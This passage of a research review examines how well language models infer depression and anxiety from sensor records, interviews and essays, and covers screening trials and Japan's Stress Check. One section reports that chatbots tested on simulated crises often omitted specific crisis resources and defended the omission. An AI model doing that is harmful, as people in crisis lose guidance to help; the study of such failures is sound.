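In a second task, GPT-4o mini predicted whether a student's score would rise well above its usual level within a few days, using examples only from that student. Its accuracy was 60% to 84%, lower than the 86% to 88% achieved by always answering "no". On GLOBEM, its best prompts beat support vector machines trained separately for each student, but the support vector machines had very little data (160 examples from ten students).

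### Inferring change without training

*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) uses personal history more simply, by giving GPT-5.4 a student's answers to one earlier questionnaire. The model infers whether the student's depression or anxiety score improved, stayed the same or worsened after at least 50 days. It also receives two weeks of sensor data from before each questionnaire, but no labeled examples from other people.

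The system divides the work among several prompts:

1. Four prompts separately compare the student's sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use at the two dates. Each includes a summary of research on how that behavior relates to depression or anxiety.
2. Another prompt combines the four comparisons with the earlier score.
3. A final prompt estimates how the student would now answer the two relevant PHQ-4 questions, and compares the total with the earlier one.

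The table gives each method's accuracy. The third column shows the best of five conventional programs, which also received the earlier score.

| Score and data | Always "stable" | Best trained program | OAK-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, GLOBEM (124 students) | 45% | 47% | 56% |
| Depression, College Experience (40 students) | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| Anxiety, GLOBEM (124 students) | 42% | 44% | 45% |
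| Anxiety, College Experience (40 students) | 35% | 47% | 48% |

The system's clearest lead was on depression in GLOBEM, where it was right for about 11 more students than the best trained program. On anxiety, it led by about one student or less. With only 40 students, an accuracy of 52% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The trained programs learned from only 290 pairs of records in GLOBEM and 93 in the College Experience data, so more data might have helped them.

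The multi-step design mattered more than the research summaries. With a single plain prompt, GPT-5.4 got exactly the same scores in three of the four tests as always answering "stable" would, which suggests that it nearly always gave that answer. On depression in GLOBEM, accuracy fell from 56% to 37% without the final questionnaire step, but only to 53% without the research summaries.

The earlier score may account for much of the success. A student who scored 0 cannot improve, and one who scored near the maximum has little room to get worse. Ji and colleagues did not test a version with the earlier score but no sensor data, so we don't know how much the watch and phone data helped. They also counted a one-point change on a scale from 0 to 6 as improvement or worsening, although it may mean little clinically. They did not check whether the system's written explanations described the data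 correctly.

### Records from people outside the training data

Predictions for a new person cannot draw on that person's history, and conventional programs trained on one group of students often do much worse on another. To address this, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, trained a language model to turn numerical records of a person's behavior into a written description, then predict a score from that description alone. The training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate predictions.

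On datasets left out of training, its errors were 3.1% to 10.1% lower than those of strong conventional programs for anxiety, and 3.2% to 9.6% lower for depression. This is better evidence for language models than most of the tests without training provide, but the gain is small. If a conventional program were off by 0.80 points on average, a 10% reduction would lower the error to 0.72.

Most of the people in these studies are students, and several of the studies use the same two datasets, GLOBEM and College Experience, so their results are less independent than if each study had recruited its own participants. Researchers have begun to study other groups, such as cancer survivors in *PULSE* (2026). The supervisor's routine differs from a student's, which could matter a great deal. She sleeps during the day twice a week because she works night shifts, while a student who suddenly starts sleeping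 during the day may be struggling.

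## Language models compared with clinical diagnosis

The sensor studies mostly checked predictions against short questionnaires. Other researchers have compared language models with clinicians' diagnoses, which are a stronger reference standard, but they used speech or written text as input instead of lifestyle answers. Fifteen minutes of talking reveals far more about a person's mood than the supervisor's record of sleep and overtime.

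The accuracy figures from these studies therefore don't apply to lifestyle records, where accuracy would probably be lower. The same kinds of error are more likely to recur, because they depend partly on the model and the prompt. A model that answers "no" too readily after reading an interview may well do the same with a survey record.

### 555 interviews and a clinician's diagnosis

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 555 adults about stressful experiences, how they had coped and who had supported them. The interviewers did not ask directly about psychiatric symptoms. Clinicians assessed each participant separately with the SCID, a diagnostic interview based on the DSM, so the transcripts do not simply contain the answers that determined the diagnosis.

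Five models read the transcripts without solved examples. For each condition, a prompt told the model to explain in two or three sentences whether the person showed signs of it, then answer yes or no. The three OpenAI models were small "Mini" versions, so the results don't show what the strongest models can do.

| Condition | Share diagnosed | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | Highest model accuracy | Lowest model accuracy |
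|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 73.0% | 72% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 49% (GPT-4o Mini) |
| Depression | 14.6% | 85.4% | 86% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 77% (GPT-4o Mini) |
| PTSD | 22.5% | 77.5% | 81% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 65% (Llama 3) |
| Any current disorder | 51.7% | 51.7% | 65% (Llama 3, GPT-5 Mini) | 57% (GPT-4.1 Mini) |

For depression, the best model barely beat a program that always answers "no", and for anxiety, no model did as well as that program. The models' predictions still contained some information, scoring between 0.16 and 0.38 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where random guessing scores about 0 and perfect predictions score 1.

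GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy on the three specific conditions but the lowest on "any current disorder". A model that rarely answers "yes" would produce this pattern, because "no" is usually right for an uncommon condition but wrong about half the time when half the participants have a disorder.

An earlier paper from the same group supports this explanation. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, tested GPT-4.1 Mini on 553 of these interviews with a prompt that asked for no explanation. The model detected only 28.4% of the participants with depression and 19.2% of those with PTSD. Its accuracy was 86.5% for depression and 81.2% for PTSD, which implies specificities of about 96% and 99%.

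Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, made the opposite error. It detected 93.8% of the depressed participants, but its accuracy of 22.4% implies a specificity of only about 10%. The table applies these figures to the employer's 1,000 staff, 100 of whom are depressed, assuming they would hold there.

| Method | Found | Missed | False alarms | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, reading an interview | 28 | 72 | About 32 | 92% |
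| Llama 3 8B, reading an interview | 94 | 6 | About 807 | 94% |
| PHQ-9 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 98% |

Of the employees who got a "no" from GPT-4.1 Mini, 92% would be well, compared with 90% of all employees. A "no" from Llama would be slightly more reliable, but only about 100 of the 1,000 employees would get one.

The 2025 paper's abstract reports up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall (also called sensitivity) on PTSD, but these figures come from different models. The model with 89% accuracy detected only 28.6% of the cases, and the one with 98% recall was only 25% accurate. The paper also reports that GPT-4.1 Mini was 86.5% accurate on anxiety but detected only 28.4% of the anxious participants. Both figures can't be correct, because 27% of the participants were anxious, and missing that many of them would limit accuracy to about 81%.

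### Protective facts and missed cases

To study the missed cases, Zhu and colleagues analyzed the explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote in the 2026 study. They used keyword lists to count mentions of symptoms, impairment (such as being unable to work) and protective facts (coping, preserved functioning and social support). They then compared the explanations for ill people the model detected with those for ill people it missed.

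| Condition | Symptom words: detected | Symptom words: missed | Protective words: detected | Protective words: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 3.52 | 4.20 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Depression | 3.35 | 3.69 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| PTSD | 4.67 | 6.34 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

Explanations for missed cases of anxiety and PTSD contained significantly more symptom words than those for detected cases. Explanations for missed cases of anxiety, PTSD and depression also contained more protective words, but the difference was statistically significant only for anxiety. For depression, the clearest difference was that explanations for missed cases mentioned impairment less often.

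The researchers conclude that the model often recognized symptoms but gave them less weight when a person seemed to be coping. They warn that these patterns in the model's written output do not reveal its internal reasoning.

Explanations that end in "no" may also contain many symptom words for the simpler reason that they list absent symptoms. In a sample explanation from the paper's appendix, the model finds no clear reports of low mood, anhedonia (loss of interest) or hopelessness. All three terms are on the list of depression symptoms, so a plain keyword count would still record three symptoms. The researchers describe no step that excludes such negations. Checking a sample of the explanations by hand would show how much this affects the counts.

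The protective list has a similar problem. It includes "therapist" and "family", which could come from a sentence about someone who is in treatment or whose family is falling apart.

It is reasonable for a model to give protective facts some weight. In a regression with the clinicians' diagnosis as the outcome, people were less likely to be diagnosed with depression when the model's explanations for them contained more protective words (standardized coefficient −0.48). The association with the model's own answers was stronger (−0.78). This is consistent with the model giving protective facts too much weight, but an explanation written to accompany an answer would be expected to relate more closely to that answer than to the diagnosis.

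A lifestyle record could lead to the same error. A colleague of the supervisor might sleep seven and a half hours, run three times a week and work regular hours. Nearly everything in his record would suggest that he is functioning well, and nothing would describe his mood. A model could easily answer "no" and cite his sleep, exercise and steady work, even if he has lost interest in everything and feels worthless. This is an inference from the interview study, which did not test lifestyle records. But the facts in his record are weak evidence of good health. In the UK Biobank data used by Sha and colleagues, for example, median sleep was seven hours both for people with depression and for people without it.

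### Differences by sex, age and race

Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy across groups. They highlight that all five models predicted depression more accurately for men than for women. For anxiety, their figures show a gap of at least 10 points in four of the five models, although they describe these differences as smaller and less consistent.

| Model | Depression: men | Depression: women | Anxiety: men | Anxiety: women |
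|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 89% | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 85% | 72% | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 79% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 91% | 82% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87% | 82% | 75% | 60% |

Accuracy depends on how common a condition is in each group, so these gaps do not prove that the models perform worse for women. Suppose 10% of the men and 19% of the women were depressed, which would fit the overall total. Always answering "no" would then be 90% accurate for men and 81% accurate for women, almost the same as GPT-4.1 Mini. Researchers need to compare sensitivity and specificity for each sex to find out whether a model misses a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men.

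The same caution applies to race and age. All five models were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate on depression for non-White participants than for White participants, and four were 8 to 15 points less accurate on anxiety. Accuracy on PTSD differed little between the two groups. The researchers combined all non-White participants because there were too few to analyze separately, which would hide any differences among them.

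Zhu and colleagues found no consistent pattern by age across the four conditions. But for PTSD, every model was 14 to 20 points less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for younger adults. Figures for people aged 65 and over are imprecise because there were only 40 people in that group.

In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of base rates by writing male and female versions of 30 published descriptions of patients with eating disorders, changing only the patient's sex. GPT-4 rated mental quality of life lower for the men (12.8) than for the women (15.1), but rated their eating disorder symptoms almost identically. The difference in quality of life was only just statistically significant, and the study did not test whether the model would miss a diagnosis.

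These results, like the errors by country in the life-satisfaction study, are a reason to test a model separately on each group it will be used for. A model whose average performance looks acceptable can still miss far more cases in one group than in another.

### Overdiagnosis on case descriptions

GPT models made the opposite error when they read descriptions of psychiatric patients. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, took cases from a book that illustrates the DSM diagnoses. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in two ways:

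- In the basic version, the model read the case and named the most likely diagnoses.
- In the guided version, it answered a series of yes-or-no questions from a professional handbook, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough. The answers led through a decision tree to a diagnosis.

*AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports results for the 93 cases, some of which the researchers used to refine the prompts. In the basic version, GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis in about 77% of cases, but only about 40% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. With the decision trees, it named the correct diagnosis slightly less often, in about 71% of cases, but about 65% of the diagnoses it gave were correct.

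The guided version still depends on the model interpreting each question correctly. Early on, the models confused substance use with medication side effects, so the researchers had to reword the questions.

In this study, the models named too many disorders per patient. But every patient in the book has a disorder, so the results don't show how often the models would call a healthy employee depressed. Karthik Sarma, who led the study, told Dolan that written cases are much easier than real diagnosis and that he would expect much worse performance in practice.

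### Why the errors can go either way

Changing the prompt alone can turn a model that flags too many people into one that flags too few. When Zhu and colleagues (2025) also asked Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before answering, the share of depressed participants it detected fell from 93.8% to 38.8%, while its accuracy rose from 22% to 63%. Accuracy also varied with the length of the text. The researchers split the interviews into pieces and averaged the model's predictions, and its accuracy on depression was 30% with the longest pieces and 16% with the shortest.

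Baihan Lin tested such choices systematically in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*. Lin applied 880 combinations of model, instruction, answer format and scoring method to 189 interviews. The 11 models were fairly small and gave no written reasoning. The reference standard was a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, not a diagnosis, but the study shows clearly how the errors shift:

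- Telling the models to count only symptoms that the person explicitly reported, and to treat all others as absent, lowered the typical share of people flagged by 27 percentage points.
- Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share flagged by 21 points, although the meaning of the question was the same.
- Two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had raised scores, the first would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30. The second would flag 80 and miss one.

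Mistral gave higher scores to nearly everyone, so most people ended up above the cutoff of 10, including many with few symptoms.

Resetting the threshold partly solves this. For each combination that had ranked 40 participants reasonably well, Lin used those participants' questionnaire scores to choose a new threshold. Average accuracy on the remaining people rose from 61% to 75%, compared with about 70% for always answering "no". Pairs of recalibrated combinations still disagreed on one person in five on average, because they ranked people differently. The corrections did not always work elsewhere. When Lin applied one type of correction to 86 new interviews, the typical share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had raised scores.

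The material also affects whether a model is more likely to report a disorder wrongly or to miss one. A casebook description contains the symptoms that justify the diagnosis, often alongside details that could suggest other disorders. The interviews in the 555-person study covered coping and support, so a model had protective facts to cite for many participants. With a lifestyle record, the more likely error depends on the person's habits. The supervisor's night shifts and drinking might push a model toward "yes", and her colleague's running might push it toward "no", even though neither record contains information about mood.

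The seriousness of the errors depends on the base rate. Suppose a model flags 77% of ill people and 30% of well people. Testing it on a casebook with no healthy patients would not reveal the false positives. Among the employer's 1,000 staff, 100 of whom have depression, the same model would flag 77 people with depression and 270 without it.

### A paper questionnaire against GPT

A simpler alternative is to ask people directly. *A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression* (Stallman and Haeffel, 2025) tested this with 930 students. The students imagined 12 bad events, such as getting a low exam grade, and wrote down what they thought would have caused each one. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how lasting and far-reaching the cause was, what consequences the event would have and what it implied about their own worth. The average rating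 is their score on the Cognitive Style Questionnaire, which measures a way of thinking that increases the risk of depression.

The researchers mostly gave GPT-4 the written causes and asked it for a risk score. They then tested whether GPT's scores and those from the paper questionnaire predicted symptoms on another questionnaire four weeks to six months later, after accounting for the students' initial symptoms. The paper questionnaire's scores predicted later symptoms. Four of the 30 GPT prompts also produced scores that did, but only two of those four did so again when the researchers repeated the prompts.

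Even those two successes are doubtful, because with 30 attempts and the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, one or two would be expected to succeed by chance. Repeating a prompt on the same students mostly tests whether GPT gives the same scores again, and the scores were nearly the same. One of the two prompts also used a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned on 75 of the students it was tested on.

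In a separate group of students, neither prompt predicted later symptoms, but the paper questionnaire did. The fine-tuned model's estimated effect in this group was similar to the original estimate but very imprecise, so the group may have been too small to detect the effect.

Among the original 930 students, initial symptoms explained about 37% of the differences in later symptoms. Adding the questionnaire raised this to 37.7%, and adding the fine-tuned model's scores instead raised it to 38.2%, so the word "outperforms" in the title is a little strong for this group. The questionnaire's advantage is that it also worked in the new group, without a search through 30 prompts.

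The comparison was also unequal, because most prompts gave GPT the written causes without the ratings. Two students wrote very similar explanations, such as not working hard enough and not being outgoing enough, but scored 5.04 and 2.46 on the questionnaire. The text did not show how permanent or far-reaching they thought these causes were. The supervisor's record similarly shows that she has little control over the pace of her work, but not whether she expects this to last or blames herself for it, which she could be asked directly.

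### How GPT links sleep and fatigue to depression

A model that reads a lifestyle record has to infer symptoms the record doesn't mention. Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, studied how GPT-4 infers unmentioned symptoms from short essays by 955 people about whether they had been depressed in the past two weeks. The model first scored the PHQ-9 symptoms each essay mentioned, then estimated the rest.

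GPT-4's total scores correlated at 0.70 with people's own PHQ-9 scores. On 209 of the essays, they correlated at 0.80 and 0.81 with the ratings of two psychology experts, who agreed with each other at 0.83. GPT-5's scores matched people's own scores slightly less well than GPT-4's did. These results are much better than those from the 555 interviews, but the essay question was directly about depression. About 96% of the essays explicitly mentioned depressed mood or its absence, so the models were largely interpreting people's own accounts of whether they were depressed.

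The estimates for unmentioned symptoms are more relevant to lifestyle data. The essays mentioned only about a quarter of the symptoms, and GPT-4's scores matched people's own answers less closely for the others, with correlations 0.18 lower on average. The researchers used regression to see which mentioned symptoms affected these estimates:

- Low mood and loss of interest raised the estimates for nearly all other symptoms.
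- Trouble sleeping raised the estimates for fatigue and appetite problems. When an essay did not mention sleep, GPT-4 inferred sleep trouble mainly from low mood, and not from fatigue or appetite.
- Nearly every other symptom raised the estimate for fatigue, but fatigue itself had little effect on the estimates for other symptoms.

GPT-4's treatment of fatigue is sensible, since people can be tired for many reasons besides depression. But a record like the supervisor's mentions short sleep and perhaps tiredness, and nothing about the two symptoms that affected GPT-4's estimates most. If the model used the same links here, it might raise her scores for fatigue and appetite but have little basis for estimating low mood or loss of interest, at least one of which is required for a diagnosis. The study did not test such records, and a model might treat "five and a half hours of sleep" differently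 from a complaint about sleeping badly.

Suicidal thoughts were especially hard to infer. They were less closely linked to other symptoms in GPT-4's ratings than in people's own answers, and GPT-4's ratings agreed much better with the experts' ratings than with those answers. This is probably because some people reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire but did not write about them, so neither the model nor the experts could detect them. The supervisor's answers about sleep, exercise and working hours would not reveal them either.

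## What follows a result: trials of screening and feedback

Accuracy studies stop at the model's prediction, but whether the prediction helps the supervisor depends on what she and other people do next. If it suggests that she may be depressed, she has to believe it and make an appointment, and a clinician has to assess her and offer a treatment that works. Even then, the prediction hasn't helped her if she would have seen a doctor anyway.

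A false positive can worry someone, label them as ill or lead to treatment they don't need, and a false negative may lead someone who is ill to put off seeing a doctor.

### The DISCOVER trial

Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)*, tested whether telling people about a positive result improves their health. They used the PHQ-9 instead of a language model. Of 4,878 adults in Germany who completed the questionnaire online, 1,178 scored 10 or more and had no diagnosis of depression or treatment for it in the past year. A computer assigned them at random to three groups:

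- One group received no feedback.
- Another received standard feedback: the result, advice to see a professional, and brief information about depression and its treatment.
- The third received the same information tailored to their symptoms, treatment preferences, health insurance, place of residence and own view of the cause.

Sikorski (2025), in *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback*, gives the results after six months:

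| Outcome | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | 3.4 points | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Sought professional help | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Reported a new diagnosis | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Started psychotherapy or antidepressants | 25% | 29% | 28% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in scores (p = 0.72). Slightly more people in the feedback groups sought help and started treatment, but those differences were not statistically significant either. Based on these counts, tailored feedback could still have raised the share seeking professional help by roughly zero to 15 percentage points.

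The feedback probably had a weak effect partly because 86% of recipients already thought that they were or might be depressed. Nearly everyone offered feedback opened it, but only about a third clicked on any of its links or information boxes.

The group without feedback had also just answered nine questions about depression. When Sikorski interviewed 26 participants, some described recognizing their symptoms while answering. The trial therefore measured the effect of feedback, not of screening as a whole. The fall in scores in all three groups does not show that the questions helped either, because people chosen for high scores tend to score lower later anyway.

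### Harm from a positive result

*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) looked for harm among 948 of the participants. Trained interviewers had assessed 820 of them by telephone and found that 306 (37%) did not have major depression, so their positive screening results were false.

Feedback did not significantly increase wrong diagnoses or unneeded treatment. In each group, about 4% to 5% reported a diagnosis and 7% to 8% started treatment despite not having had major depression at the interview. These rates look low partly because they are percentages of everyone interviewed. Among the 306 people who screened positive but did not have major depression, about 11% reported a diagnosis and 21% started treatment. Feedback is unlikely to be the cause, since these outcomes were about as common without it. Some of these people may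 also have needed treatment for another condition, such as anxiety.

Worryingly, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent after one month in 12.3% of people who got standard feedback, 8.1% of those who got tailored feedback and 6.4% of those who got none. Sikorski and colleagues suggest that receiving such feedback online might make some people feel hopeless.

The evidence for this harm is uncertain. The researchers made 16 comparisons without correcting for their number, so about one could be expected to look significant by chance. They also counted any one-step rise on a single question as a deterioration. By six months, the gap between standard feedback and none had shrunk to about one percentage point. A larger trial should check the finding. Until then, the finding is a reason not to send people automated results without offering them someone to talk to.

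Harm from being labeled as depressed is plausible, but the DISCOVER trial neither confirms it nor rules it out, because it did not measure stigma or distress immediately after the result.

### Why countries disagree about screening

An earlier trial, DEPSCREEN-INFO, had a better result. Patients with heart disease completed the PHQ-9 in a hospital ward or while waiting for an appointment. If they scored 10 or more, their doctor received the result and a description of the recommended treatment. Half of these patients also received their own result, information about treatment and contact details for a clinic, as *Depression screening with patient-targeted feedback in cardiology* describes. According to *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening*, this written feedback reduced the severity of depression after six months.

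These patients were already in contact with a doctor who knew their result, while the DISCOVER participants had to find a doctor. That may explain the different outcomes, though heart patients also differ from people who answer an online survey.

National bodies disagree about screening for depression, and what follows a result is also central to that disagreement. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening adults in 2023, and Germany's national guideline also recommends the PHQ-9 for screening. An earlier US recommendation applied only where services could provide treatment and follow-up. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care advised against routine screening of adults in 2013, and by 2016 the UK's national guideline body, NICE, no longer recommended screening in primary care.

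Supporters of screening cite separate evidence that questionnaires find most cases and that treatment helps many patients, and conclude that finding more cases should improve health. Critics want trials showing that people who are screened do better than people who get the same care without screening. If a program adds both a questionnaire and extra treatment, its success doesn't show that the questionnaire was needed. High-quality trials of screening combined with accurate diagnosis, treatment and follow-up are scarce, according to *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening*.

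This dispute concerns questionnaires that ask directly about symptoms. The case for screening with a less accurate lifestyle model is weaker, because the model would miss more ill people even if excellent care followed every positive result.

### What an all-clear does

Everyone in DISCOVER had screened positive, so the trial can't show whether a negative result delays help-seeking. An earlier Australian trial that Sikorski and colleagues cite comes closer to testing this because it included people with low scores. It randomly assigned people to receive either feedback about depression or social anxiety, or no feedback. Those given feedback on a low score were told they were unlikely to have the condition.

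Over the next three months, low scorers who received this message seemed somewhat less likely to use professional services than low scorers who didn't receive it, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.13). Only about a third of participants began the follow-up survey. The analysis also didn't separately examine people who were ill despite a low score, the group at risk of false reassurance.

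Studies of cancer give more reason for concern. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people who had seen a doctor about symptoms and been told they did not have cancer. Some later ignored new symptoms because they assumed the same harmless condition was the cause. Others felt a doctor had dismissed them and didn't want to look foolish by going back.

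In one of the studies, patients with bowel cancer who had first received a different diagnosis waited an average of 10.2 months for the right one, compared with 2.4 months for other patients. This difference exaggerates the effect of reassurance, since a wrong first diagnosis delays the right one even if the patient returns promptly. Most of the 19 studies relied on interviews about people's recollections of their illness, and only three followed people forward in time.

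The review excluded screening of people without symptoms. In *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result and potential impact*, focus group members thought that a negative result might make someone wait a little longer before seeing a doctor, but not if the symptoms persisted. Many expected other people to delay more than they would themselves. These predictions may not match what people would do.

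Depression could make false reassurance either more or less likely. People feel their own low mood, so they may disbelieve a negative screening result. But someone who already blames themselves for not coping may take the result as proof that they are weak rather than ill.

False reassurance from a language model is a plausible harm, but no published trial appears to have tested the effect of a model's all-clear. A trial would need to be very large. Suppose 5% of the people a model clears are depressed, as with the employer's lifestyle model, and 20% of those depressed people would normally seek help. Detecting a drop to 15% would take about 1,800 depressed people, and therefore about 36,000 people with a negative result. The researchers would also have to interview all 36,000 to find out who was depressed.

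The lifestyle model flags 60 of the employer's 100 depressed staff. If feedback raised the share starting treatment by 3 or 4 percentage points, taking the DISCOVER figures at face value, about two of those 60 would start treatment because of it. Of the 40 employees the model misses, about 10 would start treatment without prompting if they behaved like the DISCOVER group that got no feedback. If a false "no" led just two of those 10 to put off treatment, it would cancel the benefit.

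### When a chatbot recognizes a crisis

A person using a chatbot may also reveal an emergency, and the reply then matters more than the diagnosis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article in TIME, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The article appears to describe *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), research from the company Scale AI.

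Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages for 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a language model drafted a checklist of what a good reply should do, and clinicians heavily revised it. The researchers ran 25 models through the conversations three times, and three other language models judged the final replies. The judges' majority verdict agreed with individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

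The models passed every checklist item about recognizing the crisis in about two-thirds of cases. In 35.3% of those cases, they missed at least one item about resources, such as naming a particular crisis service. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed item and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though 18% offered none in the final reply. If that sample is typical, the models offered no route in about 2% of the crises they fully recognized. TIME's summary therefore overstates the failure. Most of the conversations with a missed item pointed to help, but the guidance was too general or left out a step.

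Some of the gap reflects different standards for a good reply. The researchers gave models their own replies beside others that met the missed items, and the models usually chose their own. Their explanations defended leaving the item out in 39.4% of the cases involving resources. The study doesn't show whether the models' or the clinicians' standard was better. The conversations were also short and simulated, and the checklists assumed US crisis services.

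Other tests use different criteria for failure. In a study published in October 2025, general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions and found that newer chatbots very rarely encourage suicide directly, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026).

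The simulated users in the Scale AI test wrote about their distress, but the supervisor's record does not mention any distress. If her employer uses a model to label 1,000 records, the model also never talks with her, so it cannot give her a phone number.

### Evidence on clinical use

Two 2026 reviews in the journal JMIR AI show that little of the research addresses these later steps. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, by Leung, Johnson and colleagues, covers 66 studies of general-purpose models published between November 2022 and March 2026. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 used existing data, and only seven collected data as people or clinicians interacted with a model.

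Leung and colleagues combined eight studies of screening and diagnosis and estimated that GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 77%. These averages are a poor guide to any particular use, because a new study's sensitivity would be expected to fall anywhere from 2% to 100%. The studies also covered different conditions, including depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Newer models may well be more accurate, but higher accuracy wouldn't show that patients benefit. Leung and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support routine unsupervised use, particularly for diagnosis, assessing risk or responding to a crisis.

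*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues) reviews 201 studies from 2019 to 2024. Most tried to detect depression in social media posts using models derived from BERT, an early language model that classifies text but doesn't hold conversations. Only 38% of the papers had an author with a medical affiliation, and 76% used English text.

Bleuze and colleagues also searched each paper for discussion of bias or clinical usefulness. They divided model development into five steps, from choosing the problem to considering what happens after release. About 82% of the papers mentioned a relevant issue, but only 20% did so for at least three steps. Only 15% discussed what happens after release, when someone has to act on the model's answers. A single sentence could count as a mention, so these figures probably overstate how seriously researchers examined the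 problems.

### What a clinician can and cannot correct

A clinician can look into other causes of the supervisor's symptoms, such as her thyroid or her shifts, and see her again in a month. A model that reads one survey will not detect any worsening the following week unless someone arranges another check.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the answers. Suppose the supervisor writes in a comment box that she would be better off dead, and the model flags it on a Saturday night. The survey company, the employer and the company doctor may each assume that one of the others will call her. In the DISCOVER trial, anyone in the three groups who reported suicidal thoughts on more than half the days immediately saw advice to seek urgent help and details of where to find it. An employer would need to plan a similar response before collecting the answers, and decide who will read them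 and how quickly.

Supporters of automated screening can reply that many people would otherwise get no assessment. Leung and colleagues point to persistent shortages of mental health staff, especially in poorer countries. This is a strong argument for finding cheaper ways to identify people who need care, but people who screen positive still need someone to treat them. If the local clinic has a six-month waiting list, flagging more people makes the wait longer unless the program also adds staff. And in DISCOVER, 41% of people who got no feedback sought professional help anyway, so we can't assume that everyone a model flags would otherwise not have sought help.

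Human review can also fail if the clinician relies too much on the model. A busy doctor who reads a fluent explanation may skip questions they would normally ask, and the explanation can rest on a mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, treated missing watch data as signs of withdrawal. Asking clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the model's answer might reduce this risk, although the model would then save them less time.

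The larger problem is deciding whom the clinician reviews. If the employer's doctor interviews only the 195 people flagged by the lifestyle model, good interviews could identify most of the 135 false alarms, but the doctor would not interview the 40 depressed employees the model missed. Finding them would require checking all 805 people with a negative result.

If the PHQ-9 worked as well for those 805 people as it did in the pooled studies, it could find about 34 of the 40, along with about 115 false alarms. But the employer would still have to give the questionnaire to four-fifths of the staff, so the lifestyle model would only save the other 195 people from answering nine questions.

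## Use by employers

Companies have long asked staff about stress, sleep and mood through annual surveys, wellness programs and occupational health services (the doctors and nurses who look after a workforce). Most of the systems described here score questionnaires by fixed rules or use conventional statistical models. Who sees the result often matters more to an employee than how the system calculates it.

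### Japan's Stress Check

The data for the Japanese sick-leave model came from the Stress Check, an annual survey that every workplace with 50 or more employees has had to offer since December 2015. Employees may decline to take it. Smaller workplaces must offer it from April 1, 2028, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's leaflet *ストレスは見えません。チェックしましょう。* (2026).

*The Stress Check Program* (Kawakami and Tsutsumi, 2016) describes how the program began as a 2010 proposal by the labor minister to screen workers for mental disorders during annual health examinations. Psychiatric societies objected that there was too little evidence for such screening and too few experts to carry it out. In 2014, parliament instead approved a program intended to prevent mental health problems and improve working conditions.

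Most of the rules concern what happens to the answers:

1. A doctor, nurse or other qualified person runs the survey. Nobody with authority over personnel decisions may do so.
2. The employee receives the result. The employer does not see it unless the employee consents.
3. An employee with a "high-stress" result may ask for an interview with a doctor, which the employer must arrange.
4. The doctor advises the employer, who must consider changes such as less overtime or a different job.
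5. The employer may not penalize the employee for needing those changes.

An employee counts as high-stress if their stress reactions, such as anxiety and low mood, are very strong. An employee with moderate reactions also counts if their job is very demanding or they have very little support. The supervisor's long hours alone would therefore not put her in this group.

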